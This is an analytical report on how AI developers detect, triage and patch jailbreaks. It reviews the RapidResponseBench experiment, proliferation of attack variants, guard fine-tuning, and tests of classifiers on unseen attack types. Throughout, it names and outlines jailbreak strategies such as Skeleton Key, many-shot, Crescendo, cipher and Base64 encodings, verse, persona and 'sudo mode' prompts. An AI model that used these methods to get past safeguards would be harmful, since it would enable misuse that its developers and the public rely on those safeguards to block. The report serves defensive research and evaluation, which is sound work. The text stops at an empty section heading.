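# Patching published jailbreaks: how fast AI developers can fix them and how far the fixes generalize

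## How developers find and fix jailbreaks after release

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text to answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. The companies that offer them to the public, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, try to stop people from using them to build weapons, break into computer networks or spread disinformation. During training, developers show a model thousands of requests that it should turn down, and it learns to refuse similar ones. They also put filters around the model and watch for accounts that misuse it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that makes these safeguards fail. Microsoft's threat researchers use nearly the same definition, as Kumari reports in *Explained*.

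Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), calls it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. So developers keep repairing their safeguards after release. A repair's value depends on how soon it arrives and how much it blocks beyond the attack that prompted it.

### The basic terms

Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant that may discuss any novel but must never reveal how one ends. A customer who asks outright for the ending of a new thriller gets a refusal. Another customer asks the assistant to play a gossipy librarian telling her sister about the thriller, and gets the ending. The librarian prompt is a jailbreak. It is narrow if it works only for that thriller, and universal if it works for every novel in the shop. More generally, a universal jailbreak is one technique that works on a whole class of forbidden requests. In practice, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests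 the security of AI models, counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026).

A safety classifier, also called a guard or guardrail model, is a separate and usually smaller model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks any it scores as harmful. The bookshop's classifier might read each draft answer and withhold any that describes a final chapter. A false positive occurs when the classifier blocks a harmless request, such as a customer's question about whether the summer sale ends on Friday.

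Developers deliberately accept some false positives. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on a band of requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. In the bookshop example, the classifier would also block questions about the second-last chapter. A customer who gets a question about that chapter past the classifier has found a jailbreak, but still doesn't know how the book ends. Anthropic calls this kind of jailbreak minor.

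The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer. If customers send a hundred librarian prompts and thirty produce an ending, the rate is 30%. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who catalogued 116 distinct jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, point out that recent models already refuse many hostile prompts without an added defence. A low rate is therefore easy to misread, and a defence should be judged by how much it lowers the rate. If the bookshop's assistant refuses 95 of a hundred librarian prompts by itself and 98 with the classifier switched on, the classifier accounts for three of the refusals.

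### Why some researchers turned to repair

Interest in fast repair grew out of disappointment with defences meant to be permanent. Computer vision researchers had written thousands of papers over a decade trying to build image classifiers that altered images couldn't fool. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that existing attacks, properly tuned, often broke new defences, and in 2024 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described the decade's results as "limited progress". Language models seemed to be following the same pattern. One of the strongest defences of 2024 rerouted a model's internal representations to cut off harmful output, and outsiders publicly broke it within hours of its release.

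Given this history, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly adapt their defences from a handful of observed examples, instead of trying to build a static system that resists everything. They thought this approach makes sense where each failure does little damage, so that the developer has time to act, but that relying on it alone may be inadequate where a single answer could cause great harm.

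### The repair loop

Discovering a jailbreak is the first step in fixing it and the one the developer controls least. The detection lag, the time between a jailbreak's first use and the developer learning of it, depends largely on what other people choose to do.

Some people who find jailbreaks try to report them to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. (Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies.) Google relies on buttons inside its products that let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, gives an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and got an automated reply.

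Bounty programmes pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. 0DIN, which runs one, says it receives hundreds of submissions each month. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both require participants to keep their work secret. Anthropic's secrecy terms cover even jailbreaks it has since fixed. Anthropic's newer channel for cyberattack jailbreaks pays nothing but lets anyone submit without signing a secrecy agreement.

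Developers also search their own records, where a slower and more expensive review may catch answers that got past the safeguards. Anthropic used this kind of monitoring to find a team of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who were using its model Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. But *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article republished by The Spokesman-Review, reports that the volume of traffic is enormous and that companies are wary of barring legitimate users.

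Some finders post the jailbreak publicly, which alerts the developer and attackers at the same time. Others keep it private so they can use it before the developer fixes it. This secrecy affects claims about how fast companies respond, because the jailbreaks that take longest to detect are the least likely to appear in records of response times.

When a report arrives, the developer's staff run the prompt against the live system to learn whether it works, how often, and which safeguard failed. People can disagree about which safeguard failed. In June 2026 an AI researcher posted what looked like a jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, an old and common weakness, and that separate classifiers enforce the protections against the gravest risks. Anthropic may well be right, but it was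 assessing its own safeguard.

Developers triage jailbreaks to decide whether to act and how urgently. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyberattack jailbreaks. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it unlocks, how little effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. The total sets a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the last. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere, the level is 0 whatever the other scores. Staff may later raise the level but never lower it. They may raise it, for example, when no near-term fix exists because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model.

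The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since released a draft of a similar scheme, as Tom's Hardware reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. For now, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write, developers grade reports themselves and set their own dates for a fix. Sometimes they leave a jailbreak unfixed. The security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a simple pretext that got Claude to attack computer networks, and it still worked weeks later. The Spokesman-Review reports that a company might leave it unfixed because blocking it could also stop firms from testing their own defences.

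If the developer decides on a patch, staff need many examples to build it from, but a single report supplies only one. They can get more through proliferation, in which a language model writes variants of the observed jailbreak that keep the method and change the request. From one librarian prompt about a thriller, the bookshop could produce a thousand about other novels. It would also want many innocent questions about librarians, because without them the new classifier might learn to block harmless questions about them too.

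Staff then change the defence and test whether the change makes the model less useful. A patch that blocks every request will stop every jailbreak, so an attack success rate means little without a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark pairs each of its more than a thousand adversarial prompts with a similar harmless one. One score measures how readily a model gives harmful answers, and another measures how often it refuses the harmless prompts.

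The time to fix runs from when the developer learns of the jailbreak to when the patch goes live. Attackers can use the jailbreak during both the detection lag and the time to fix, but companies usually have a figure only for the time to fix. Developers can patch a system that runs on their own servers, but they cannot recall a model whose files people have already downloaded, and those people can remove the safeguards altogether.

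After deploying a fix, developers watch for slightly changed versions of the jailbreak and for the original working again after an unrelated update. Anthropic has said it is setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Outside testers can also help developers find and fix weaknesses before release, when failures do less harm. OpenAI describes rounds in which the UK's AI Security Institute probed prototype safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again.

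### Where a patch can go

Developers can patch a jailbreak in several places, each with a different tradeoff between speed and how far the fix generalizes. The ratings below are inferred from how each kind of patch works, not from timed comparisons.

| Place | Speed | Reach | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the main model | Slowest, because staff must recheck everything the model does | Potentially widest; may carry over to phrasings that nobody listed | The model may grow overcautious on unrelated topics |
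| Retraining a safety classifier | Fast | Attacks that resemble the training examples | False positives near the blocked topic, and some delay |
| Text rules | Fastest to write | Wording that matches a pattern; a respelling may escape | Blocks innocent text that happens to match |
| Added system instruction | Fast, a change of a few sentences | Every conversation, as far as the model obeys it | Ordinary answers may change as well |
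| Account ban | Immediate, once staff identify the user | One account; the jailbreak still works for everyone else | None for most people, severe for anyone banned by mistake |

Developers can write text rules and system instructions faster than they can train a new classifier. But a classifier learns from examples, so it has some chance of blocking prompts its developers never saw, and it is usually the fastest patch of this kind to make. This is mostly because it is separate from the main model. Retraining the main model can disturb its other abilities, such as writing poems, debugging software or answering tax questions. A classifier only decides whether to block a text. Developers can retrain it on the new jailbreaks and a stock of harmless requests, check how often it misses jailbreaks or blocks harmless requests, and deploy it without changing the main model. It is also smaller, so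 it costs less to train.

Some versions are even lighter. Peng and colleagues tried one that adds the known jailbreaks most similar to each request to the classifier's input as examples, without retraining the classifier. Another converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and fits a simple statistical rule to those numbers.

A classifier can flag harmless requests because it learns a boundary from its training examples, and some harmless requests lie close to that boundary. When Anthropic patched a bypass of Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier in June 2026, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests.

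### Four tests of whether a fix generalizes

Suppose the bookshop has patched its classifier after the librarian prompt about the thriller. The easiest test is to try the same strategy with a new request, such as using the librarian prompt to ask for the ending of a romance. If the jailbreak still works, the classifier has learned to recognise the thriller's title rather than the strategy.

A harder test uses a variant of the known strategy that the defence has not been trained on. A variant keeps the same idea but changes the text substantially. For example, the customer might replace the librarian with a taxi driver, or write the librarian prompt in Portuguese with half the words misspelled.

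A new strategy also drops the original idea. The customer no longer plays a role and instead asks small questions over twenty minutes, about who attends the funeral and who inherits the house, until the answers reveal the ending. No single question resembles anything in the classifier's training data.

The hardest test uses an adaptive attacker, who sends the librarian prompt, sees it fail, changes a few words and tries again, working out what triggers the block. The other tests use lists of attacks written in advance, so their results are percentages. An adaptive attack is a search, so a more natural measure is how much the attacker spends before succeeding. FAR.AI's leaderboard reports this cost, although it tested finished systems rather than responses to a particular patch. Finding a working universal jailbreak cost about $58 on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.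 On Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same method had found none after more than $14,200 of spending.

Research papers often sort results into "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution", which can hide the difference between a variant and a new strategy. Peng and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for unseen variants of strategies that the defence has already encountered. They acknowledge that attackers who knew how the response system worked might design new strategies to exploit it. The line between a variant and a new strategy is also a matter of judgement. Researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by putting requests into verse. This could be called a new strategy or another variant of disguising a request, and the choice affects how good a defence's record looks.

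### Two expectations about the supply of jailbreaks

As developers patch more jailbreaks, new ones may or may not become harder to find. They should become harder to find if each patch closes a whole family of attacks, because the number of families is limited. But if each patch closes only one hole among very many, attackers can move on to the next.

The number of jailbreaks left after a series of patches depends on what share each patch removes. If each patch removes a fifth of the jailbreaks that still work, twenty patches leave about 1% of the original number, compared with 98% if each removes a thousandth. A company could ship every patch within hours of a report in either case, so its speed alone doesn't show how many jailbreaks remain.

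Google leans towards the pessimistic view. It has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Spokesman-Review describes the years since late 2022 as the pessimists would: "Close one loophole, and another would open." Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers behind the verse attack, told the newspaper that rewriting a prompt in nearly any style can have the same effect.

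FAR.AI's results give some support to both sides. Its testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those counts suggest a very large supply, but the jailbreaks recombined a much shorter list of techniques, so one good patch might block many of them together. The same method failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that developers can block most of what is already public. Those two models may still have universal jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

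New ways to jailbreak models keep appearing while developers patch the old ones. Models increasingly work as agents, which call other programs, keep memories and read outside documents. Mia and colleagues note that hostile instructions can enter through any of these, and a patch for the chat window may not block them. The optimists are therefore right only if patches close families of jailbreaks faster than new products open them. In that case, finding the next jailbreak should get harder with each patch, whereas if the pessimists are right, the difficulty should stay roughly the same however quickly developers patch.

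## The first experiment on fixing jailbreaks from a few examples

A developer who patches a jailbreak wants the fix to block similar attacks too. In November 2024 Peng and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, New York University and MATS (a training programme for AI safety researchers), published the first experiment designed to measure how well fixes do this. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, simulates the response to a newly discovered jailbreak. The researchers adapted a defence to a few successful attacks, then tested it with attack prompts that weren't among those examples.

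In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with new classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the experiment as an important reason the company believes fast fixes are feasible, and sets a goal of strengthening its classifiers within "days to weeks" of finding a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues defended three language models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since released far stronger ones, so the exact percentages probably don't hold for current products.

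### The attacks and their variants

Peng and colleagues drew three random, non-overlapping sets of 100 forbidden requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions that jailbreak researchers often use. They used the first set for the jailbreaks that the developer is assumed to observe, the second to test whether the adapted defence blocked the same strategies on new requests, and the third to test it against variants of those strategies.

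For each set, the researchers ran six published black-box attack strategies, in which the attacker sees the model's answers but not its inner workings.

| Strategy | General method | What the variant changes |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works | Adds foreign words, stray characters and misspellings |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request inside another task, such as completing a table or a program | Uses a different task, completing a paragraph |
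| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to replace its refusals with warnings | Adds a second instruction that conflicts with refusing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Moves towards a forbidden topic over several messages | Disguises the user's messages with simple encodings |
| Cipher | Puts the request into code | Uses a different code |

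In each system under attack, Llama-Guard-2, a safety classifier from Meta, screened the user's request, and a language model answered it if the guard let it through. The researchers tried three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The guard screened only inputs, which adds little delay and lets users see the answer as the model writes it.

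At first the many-shot attack failed completely because the guard easily spotted the harmful examples in the prompt. The researchers then altered the attack so that it misled the guard too. The guard is itself a language model, so attackers can manipulate it in some of the same ways. The altered attack still never worked on GPT-4o, and they left that combination out.

A larger Llama model labelled each answer as harmful or not, and the researchers treated its labels as correct. They assumed that a developer can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has received it. A thorough check might be too slow or expensive to run live on every conversation.

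To measure how much the patches hindered ordinary users, the researchers counted how often each patched system refused messages from WildChat, an open collection of real messages to ChatGPT. Automatic filters had already removed inappropriate messages.

### How one jailbreak becomes a thousand

Proliferation starts with a single observed jailbreak. Peng and colleagues gave the jailbreak and a different harmful request to a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to summarise the jailbreak's strategy, then write a new prompt that used the same strategy and structure for the new request. The model's own safety training could make it refuse, so the researchers took steps to make it comply.

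They repeated this until they had 1,000 attempts for each strategy, spread evenly over different harmful requests. Six observed jailbreaks, one per strategy, produced roughly 6,000 training examples, or 5,000 for GPT-4o, on which only five strategies worked. The researchers gave the model one jailbreak at a time because they assumed that a developer can't tell which observed attacks share a strategy.

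A classifier trained on a single prompt may learn to rely on any feature of it, such as the topic or an odd turn of phrase. The topic varies across a thousand generated prompts while the method stays roughly the same, so the method becomes the most reliable sign of an attack. Machine learning researchers call this data augmentation, and they similarly train image classifiers on rotated and cropped copies of each photograph.

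Many of the generated prompts missed their target. When the researchers asked for a prompt about making a bomb, the model once wrote one about a device for warning the community of an emergency. One of the samples that the paper presents as faithful also shifts to a different harm from the one requested. The training sets contained about as many prompts as the model had attempted, which suggests that the failures were included. Evidently the examples can be useful even if many are flawed.

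### Five ways to build the patch

Peng and colleagues used the generated examples in five different defences, all of which also drew on harmless WildChat messages.

The first defence was a filter made of text rules. For each known jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a regular expression, a formula that matches any text with a certain pattern. For example, a rule might match every message in which "librarian" follows "imagine you are" within ten words. A program checked that each rule matched the jailbreak and none of a set of harmless messages, and Claude had up to five attempts to write one that passed. The filter blocked any message that matched at least one rule.

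For the second defence, the researchers trained Llama-Guard-2 further on the jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless messages. They made one pass through the data, using a low-compute method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. They then reset the threshold score at which the guard blocks a message so that the system refused as often on the training data as it had before.

The third defence, called Embedding in the paper, was the simple statistical rule fitted to a numerical version of each message. During fitting, each harmless message counted five times as much as a jailbreak, which discourages false positives.

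The fourth defence, the few-shot guard, skipped the retraining and showed the guard the five known jailbreaks most similar to each incoming message.

The fifth defence added a short reminder to the end of the user's message, such as a note that the model should follow its ethical guidelines even in hypothetical scenarios. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a reminder for each known jailbreak and revised it up to five times, stopping once the defended model refused the jailbreak but still answered a harmless message. The system matched new messages to reminders by similarity. Of the five defences, only this one relies on the defended model to refuse.

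### What the patches achieved

The fine-tuned guard did best. After one observed example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on known strategies and 93.6% on variants. The abstract gives the same results as factors: more than 240 on known strategies and more than 15 on variants. A cut of 99.6% leaves 0.4% of the original rate, and 1 divided by 0.004 is 250. A cut of 93.6% leaves 6.4%, and 1 divided by 0.064 is about 15.6. (The small mismatch between 250 and 240 comes from rounding.)

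The gap between the two results is larger than the percentages make it look. The variants still got through 16 times as often as the known strategies (6.4% compared with 0.4%).

Peng and colleagues show absolute success rates mainly in charts, but their text allows a rough estimate. With one observed example per strategy, attacks on the fine-tuned guard succeeded about 1.3% of the time across the two test sets combined. If the two sets count equally and their attacks were equally successful before the patch, the starting rate was about 38%, and the patch cut it to about 0.15% for known strategies and 2.4% for variants. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, but the estimate shows that variants must account for nearly all of the remaining successes.

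The factor of 240 depends on very few successful attacks. Six strategies, 100 requests and three models make 1,800 attempts, or 1,700 without many-shot on GPT-4o. If the success rate after the patch was 0.15%, only two or three of these attacks succeeded. Even if every attack had worked before the patch, a 240-fold reduction would leave only about seven successes out of 1,700. One more success could have lowered the factor below 200. The result for variants is more stable because, by the same estimate, about 40 attacks succeeded.

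Text rules were nearly as quick to learn, cutting attack success on known strategies more than 15-fold after one example of each. But text rules and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on variants than the fine-tuned guard did. This is expected for text rules, because several of the variants mostly change spelling, encoding or format. The few-shot guard held up better on variants than either of them. The defensive reminder sometimes did better on variants than on the original strategies, perhaps because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack's exact form.

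Results generally improved as the researchers supplied more observed examples, up to 25 per strategy. But the first example alone produced large gains, which matters to a developer who may have only one report to work from.

All five defences refused more harmless messages than the unpatched system did. Peng and colleagues call the increases acceptable and the fine-tuned guard's increase minimal. They plot the rates but don't give figures in the text. The threshold adjustment partly explains the guard's low refusal rate. But the guard also blocked far more jailbreaks at roughly the same level of strictness, so it must have become better at telling them from harmless messages.

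An appendix charts the results by strategy and by language model. This breakdown matters more than the averages to anyone defending a real system, because an attacker would soon settle on whichever strategy works best. An average of 2.4% over six strategies could mean that each works 2.4% of the time, or that five never work and the sixth works about 14% of the time.

### How much of the gain came from proliferation

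To test whether proliferation was responsible, Peng and colleagues varied the number of generated prompts from none to 1,000 per strategy, always starting from one observed example. When they had fewer than 1,000, they repeated the prompts they had until the training set reached its usual size, so that only the variety of the prompts changed.

Attacks on the fine-tuned guard succeeded 12% of the time when it was trained without generated prompts and about 1.3% of the time when it was trained with the full thousand. By the estimate above, training on the examples alone had already stopped about two thirds of the attacks that used to succeed, and proliferation stopped most of the rest.

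The other defences improved less. The attack success rate roughly halved against text rules and against the embedding classifier. Without proliferation, the defensive reminder did better than both text rules and the fine-tuned guard, but it barely improved with more examples and ended up behind. A developer who has to act within minutes, before anyone can generate a large training set, might therefore do well to add a reminder first and replace it later with a retrained guard, though the experiment did not test this sequence.

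A more capable proliferation model made less difference. The researchers compared models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, ranked by their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard fell by about 40% between the weakest model and the strongest, though not steadily, and the rates for the other defences hardly changed. Peng and colleagues suggest several reasons why models with higher scores didn't always produce better training data. For example, a strong model may write prompts that are too similar, or its safety training may make it harder to get it to write jailbreaks. This is mostly good news for companies, since running a mid-sized model many times is usually easier than obtaining a better one.

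### What a low success rate means over many tries

An attacker usually needs just one success and can keep trying, so a success rate of 1.3% can still leave a model vulnerable. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At a 1.3% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.987^100, or about 73%.

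The table applies the same formula to the other rates. The 0.15% and 2.4% are the estimates from above.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (known strategies, patched) | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
| 1.3% (both test sets, patched) | 12% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 2.4% (variants, patched) | 22% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 12% (patched without proliferation) | 72% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

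Proliferation raises the average number of tries before a success from about 8 to about 77. This helps, particularly if the developer notices dozens of blocked attempts from one account, but it won't stop a patient attacker who goes unnoticed.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the same formula to show why researchers can't compare attacks fairly if one gets more tries than another. They also sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 100 times each in their original wording, with no jailbreak. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. Llama 2 gave no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but after 100 tries a strict judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

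This result also shows how easily a small test can miss a weakness. If every request had the same fixed chance of success on each try, a 50% success rate after 100 tries would mean a chance of about 0.7% per try. A test that sent each of the 50 requests once would then produce no successful jailbreaks about 70% of the time.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, and in real attacks they aren't. One reason is that some requests are easier to unlock than others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) models each request as having its own success probability and treats repeated tries as independent only once that probability is fixed. If half of all requests succeed 2.6% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 1.3%, but the attacker's chance after a hundred tries at one request is about 46%, down from 73%. In the extreme case, where 1.3% of requests always work and the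 rest never do, repetition doesn't help the attacker. So with an average rate of 1.3%, an attacker who only repeats the same kind of attempt has at most a 73% chance of success after a hundred tries.

The guard introduces a different kind of dependence, because a classifier normally gives the same text the same score each time. An attacker who resends a blocked prompt will see it blocked again, but a prompt that the guard misses will keep getting through until the developer patches the guard. An attacker may therefore fail for days, then find a prompt that works and succeed repeatedly. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) includes this in a mathematical model of breaches. Once an attacker has broken a defence, it stays broken for that attacker until someone discovers the attacker, and then the defender can repair everything. In the model, each attacker has to break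 the defences separately. Jailbreaks are worse in this respect, because the finder can post the prompt online for everyone else to use.

Adaptive attackers, whom Peng and colleagues didn't test, also learn from each failure, which raises their chance of success on the next try. But the developer may notice the failed tries and close the account. A real attacker's odds could therefore be well above or below 73%, so the figure is best treated as an illustration of how quickly small chances add up.

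How many successes an attacker needs matters too. *The Great Pretender* proposes a stricter measure that counts a request as jailbroken only if every one of several tries succeeds. This suits an attacker who wants dependable help with a long project. Such an attacker would do very badly against a guard that lets through 1.3% of tries at random, but might do very well against a guard with one stable hole, even if the average success rate were the same.

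### Where the test was easier than a real attack

The experiment assumes that the developer has already found the jailbreak. Every observed example was a successful attack, and the defence adapted to it without any delay for detection. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response depends on finding jailbreaks before malicious users exploit them, but RapidResponseBench doesn't test this. They assume that a developer can identify harmful answers afterwards, which is reasonable up to a point. Anthropic says that its monitors of past conversations perform better than its live classifiers because they have fewer limits on time and computing. But monitors can still miss harmful answers, and the benchmark contains no jailbreaks that a monitor missed.

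The judge could also have been wrong. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that widely used judges based on GPT-4 overestimate attack success by an average of 27%, often because an answer is harmful but doesn't address the request. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, the attack succeeded 96.0% of the time if they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase, but 2.7% of the time if the judge also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing. In many cases the model had only translated the request back into English.

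Judge error is less of a problem for Peng and colleagues' results because they used one judge throughout and report mostly reductions. If the judge exaggerated success by the same proportion before and after the patch, the reductions would be unaffected. But when only two or three attacks out of 1,700 get through, one mistaken verdict changes the result by a third or more.

The measure of harmless refusals favoured the fine-tuned guard. Llama-Guard-2 had probably never trained on WildChat before the experiment. The researchers trained it on WildChat messages and then measured its refusals on WildChat, and they acknowledge that part of its low refusal rate comes from fitting this kind of traffic. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because a company could do the same with its own users' messages. But most WildChat messages are far from the line between harmless and harmful. The guard might wrongly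 refuse questions from a locksmith or a toxicologist, but these are too rare in WildChat to change the average much. The harmless prompts in Scale AI's Fortress benchmark would be a harder test.

The guard also started from a low base, so it had plenty of room to improve. *WildGuard* (2024) found that Llama-Guard-2 did reasonably well on straightforward messages but lagged far behind GPT-4 at spotting adversarial jailbreaks. The paper's own general guard, trained on a broad collection of examples, reduced the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%, a factor of 33, without separate patching for each new attack. The attacks and models differ from those in RapidResponseBench, so the factors don't show which approach is better. But starting with a better guard might have achieved some of the gain that Peng and colleagues credit to rapid response. Testing a strong general guard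 with and without patching would have separated the effect of patching from the effect of a better starting guard.

The benchmark counts how many examples a defence needs and, despite its name, doesn't measure speed. The text gives no times for generating the prompts, training the guard or checking the result. One pass over about 12,000 short texts is a small job for a company that trains large models. Most of a real patch's delay probably comes from steps the benchmark leaves out, such as confirming the report, deciding how serious it is and testing the new guard on live traffic.

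Some simplifications made the defender's job harder. The system screened only inputs, while Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 also screen outputs, so they can catch a harmful answer even when the request looked harmless. In the main comparison, the defence also saw only one example of each jailbreak strategy, while a popular jailbreak on a live service might yield hundreds of examples.

The most serious limitation is that the variants closely resemble attacks the guard had already seen. The many-shot variant is the same attack with more examples, and the Cipher variant replaces one code with another. The guard also trained on all six strategies together, and some of them overlap. The PAIR variant adds foreign words, misspellings and random characters, which are the same three disguises used by the original ReNeLLM attack in the training data. The Crescendo variant hides messages in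 simple encodings, and the guard had already trained on the Cipher attacks, which also use encodings. Both variants therefore largely combine two things that the guard had seen separately.

Even the new requests may not have been entirely new. AdvBench contains duplicates and near-duplicates, and Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset that earlier researchers had chosen to avoid them. Peng and colleagues drew their three sets at random and made sure that no request appeared twice, but nearly identical requests could still have landed in different sets. If that happened often, the guard could have detected some attacks by their topic as well as their strategy.

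Finally, the attacks did not adapt to the patched guard. The researchers generated the test prompts in advance with each strategy, then measured how many each defence stopped. PAIR normally revises a prompt until it works, but in this test it could not revise its prompts after the patch. A real attacker could, and might also try a strategy outside the six tested. The guard had trained on examples of all six, so the 93.6% does not show how well it would stop a new one.

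## Laboratory tests on attack types the defence has not seen

Since Peng and colleagues' experiment, other researchers have trained or equipped a defence with some jailbreaks and tested it on others. In the most favourable result, a classifier caught every prompt of a type missing from its training data. In a stricter test, a guard missed 26% of unfamiliar attacks after twenty rounds of patching. The results differ partly because the researchers defined "unseen" differently.

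### Changing only the form of a request

A guard that blocks a harmful request in plain English may miss the same request in another form. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how large this effect can be. Some of the researchers work for Transurban, a toll road company whose customer assistant runs on a language model.

They took 100 harmful requests and rewrote each in three ways: inside instructions that give the model a persona, inside computer code, and in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. They then counted how many prompts LlamaGuard-8B flagged. (It belongs to the same family of Meta guards as the one Peng and colleagues adapted.)

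| Form of the request | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Plain English | 72% |
| Persona instructions | 50% |
| Computer code | 20% |
| Base64 | 12% |

The underlying requests were the same in all four rows. With 100 prompts in each, the gap between 20% and 12% could easily be chance, but the fall from 72% to 12% could not. The test covers only the guard, so some of the 88% of Base64 prompts it missed might still have failed because the main model refused them or couldn't decode them.

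The verse attack on 31 AI systems changed the text less, since its prompts stayed in ordinary language. It probably worked partly because safety training consists mostly of ordinary prose, so a model may not connect a poem with the requests it has learned to refuse. The attack shows that a small change may be enough, but it doesn't show how well a patch against verse would work or whether the patch would also stop requests written in other forms, such as a legal contract.

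### Leaving one type of jailbreak out of the training data

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a classifier on types of jailbreak that had been removed from its training data. The researchers combined two public collections containing about 1,480 jailbreak prompts and 13,700 ordinary ones, and trained several kinds of classifier on them. The best was a version of BERT, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. When the researchers split the prompts at random, so that the training and test data contained the same types, BERT caught 98.3% of jailbreaks on average over 30 runs.

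The harder test required knowing each prompt's type, but most prompts had no label. The researchers trained additional classifiers on the labelled prompts, with an accuracy of more than 80%, and used them to label the rest. Then, for each of the five types with enough examples, they trained BERT on the prompts of all other types and tested it on the type they had left out.

| Type left out | What the prompt does | Share caught |
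|---|---|---|
| Character role play | Gives the model a part to play | 96% |
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Claims special access rights | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreak | Asks the model to act out being jailbroken | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Argues that breaking the rules is morally right | 92% |

These numbers are high, but some attack types were newer to the classifier than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreak all belong to one group, in which the prompt claims that the model has greater powers. When they left one of these out of the training data, its close relatives stayed in, so the test was closer to a test on variants than to one on a new strategy.

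No other attack type closely resembles ethical appeal, and the classifier did worst on it. It missed 8% of these prompts, compared with 1.7% when it had been trained on every type. The authors conclude that the more distinct a strategy is, the less likely the classifier is to catch it.

The researchers also note that the training sets differed in size. Role play is the most common type, so removing it left the least training data. The 96% for role play therefore reflects both an unfamiliar strategy and a smaller training set. Training on the same number of prompts each time would have separated the two effects.

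The labels probably made the test easier too. A prompt could have more than one label, so an ethical appeal might also contain a role play, a type the classifier had been trained on. Labelling errors could also have left some ethical appeals in the training data under another label. The researchers' tally of labelled prompts lists 112 role plays but only ten ethical appeals, so the 92% may rest on few examples.

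A more basic problem is that the prompts came largely from the same kind of source, online communities that shared ways to jailbreak ChatGPT. They often contained words such as "OpenAI", "ethical" and "guidelines". A classifier could catch new jailbreaks by detecting such words alone, and it would then miss attacks that didn't contain them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that talk about the developer and its rules could serve as a warning sign. A Base64 string or a poem need not contain any such talk, and the study left out non-English prompts and strings of random characters.

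### A guard and an attacker that improve together

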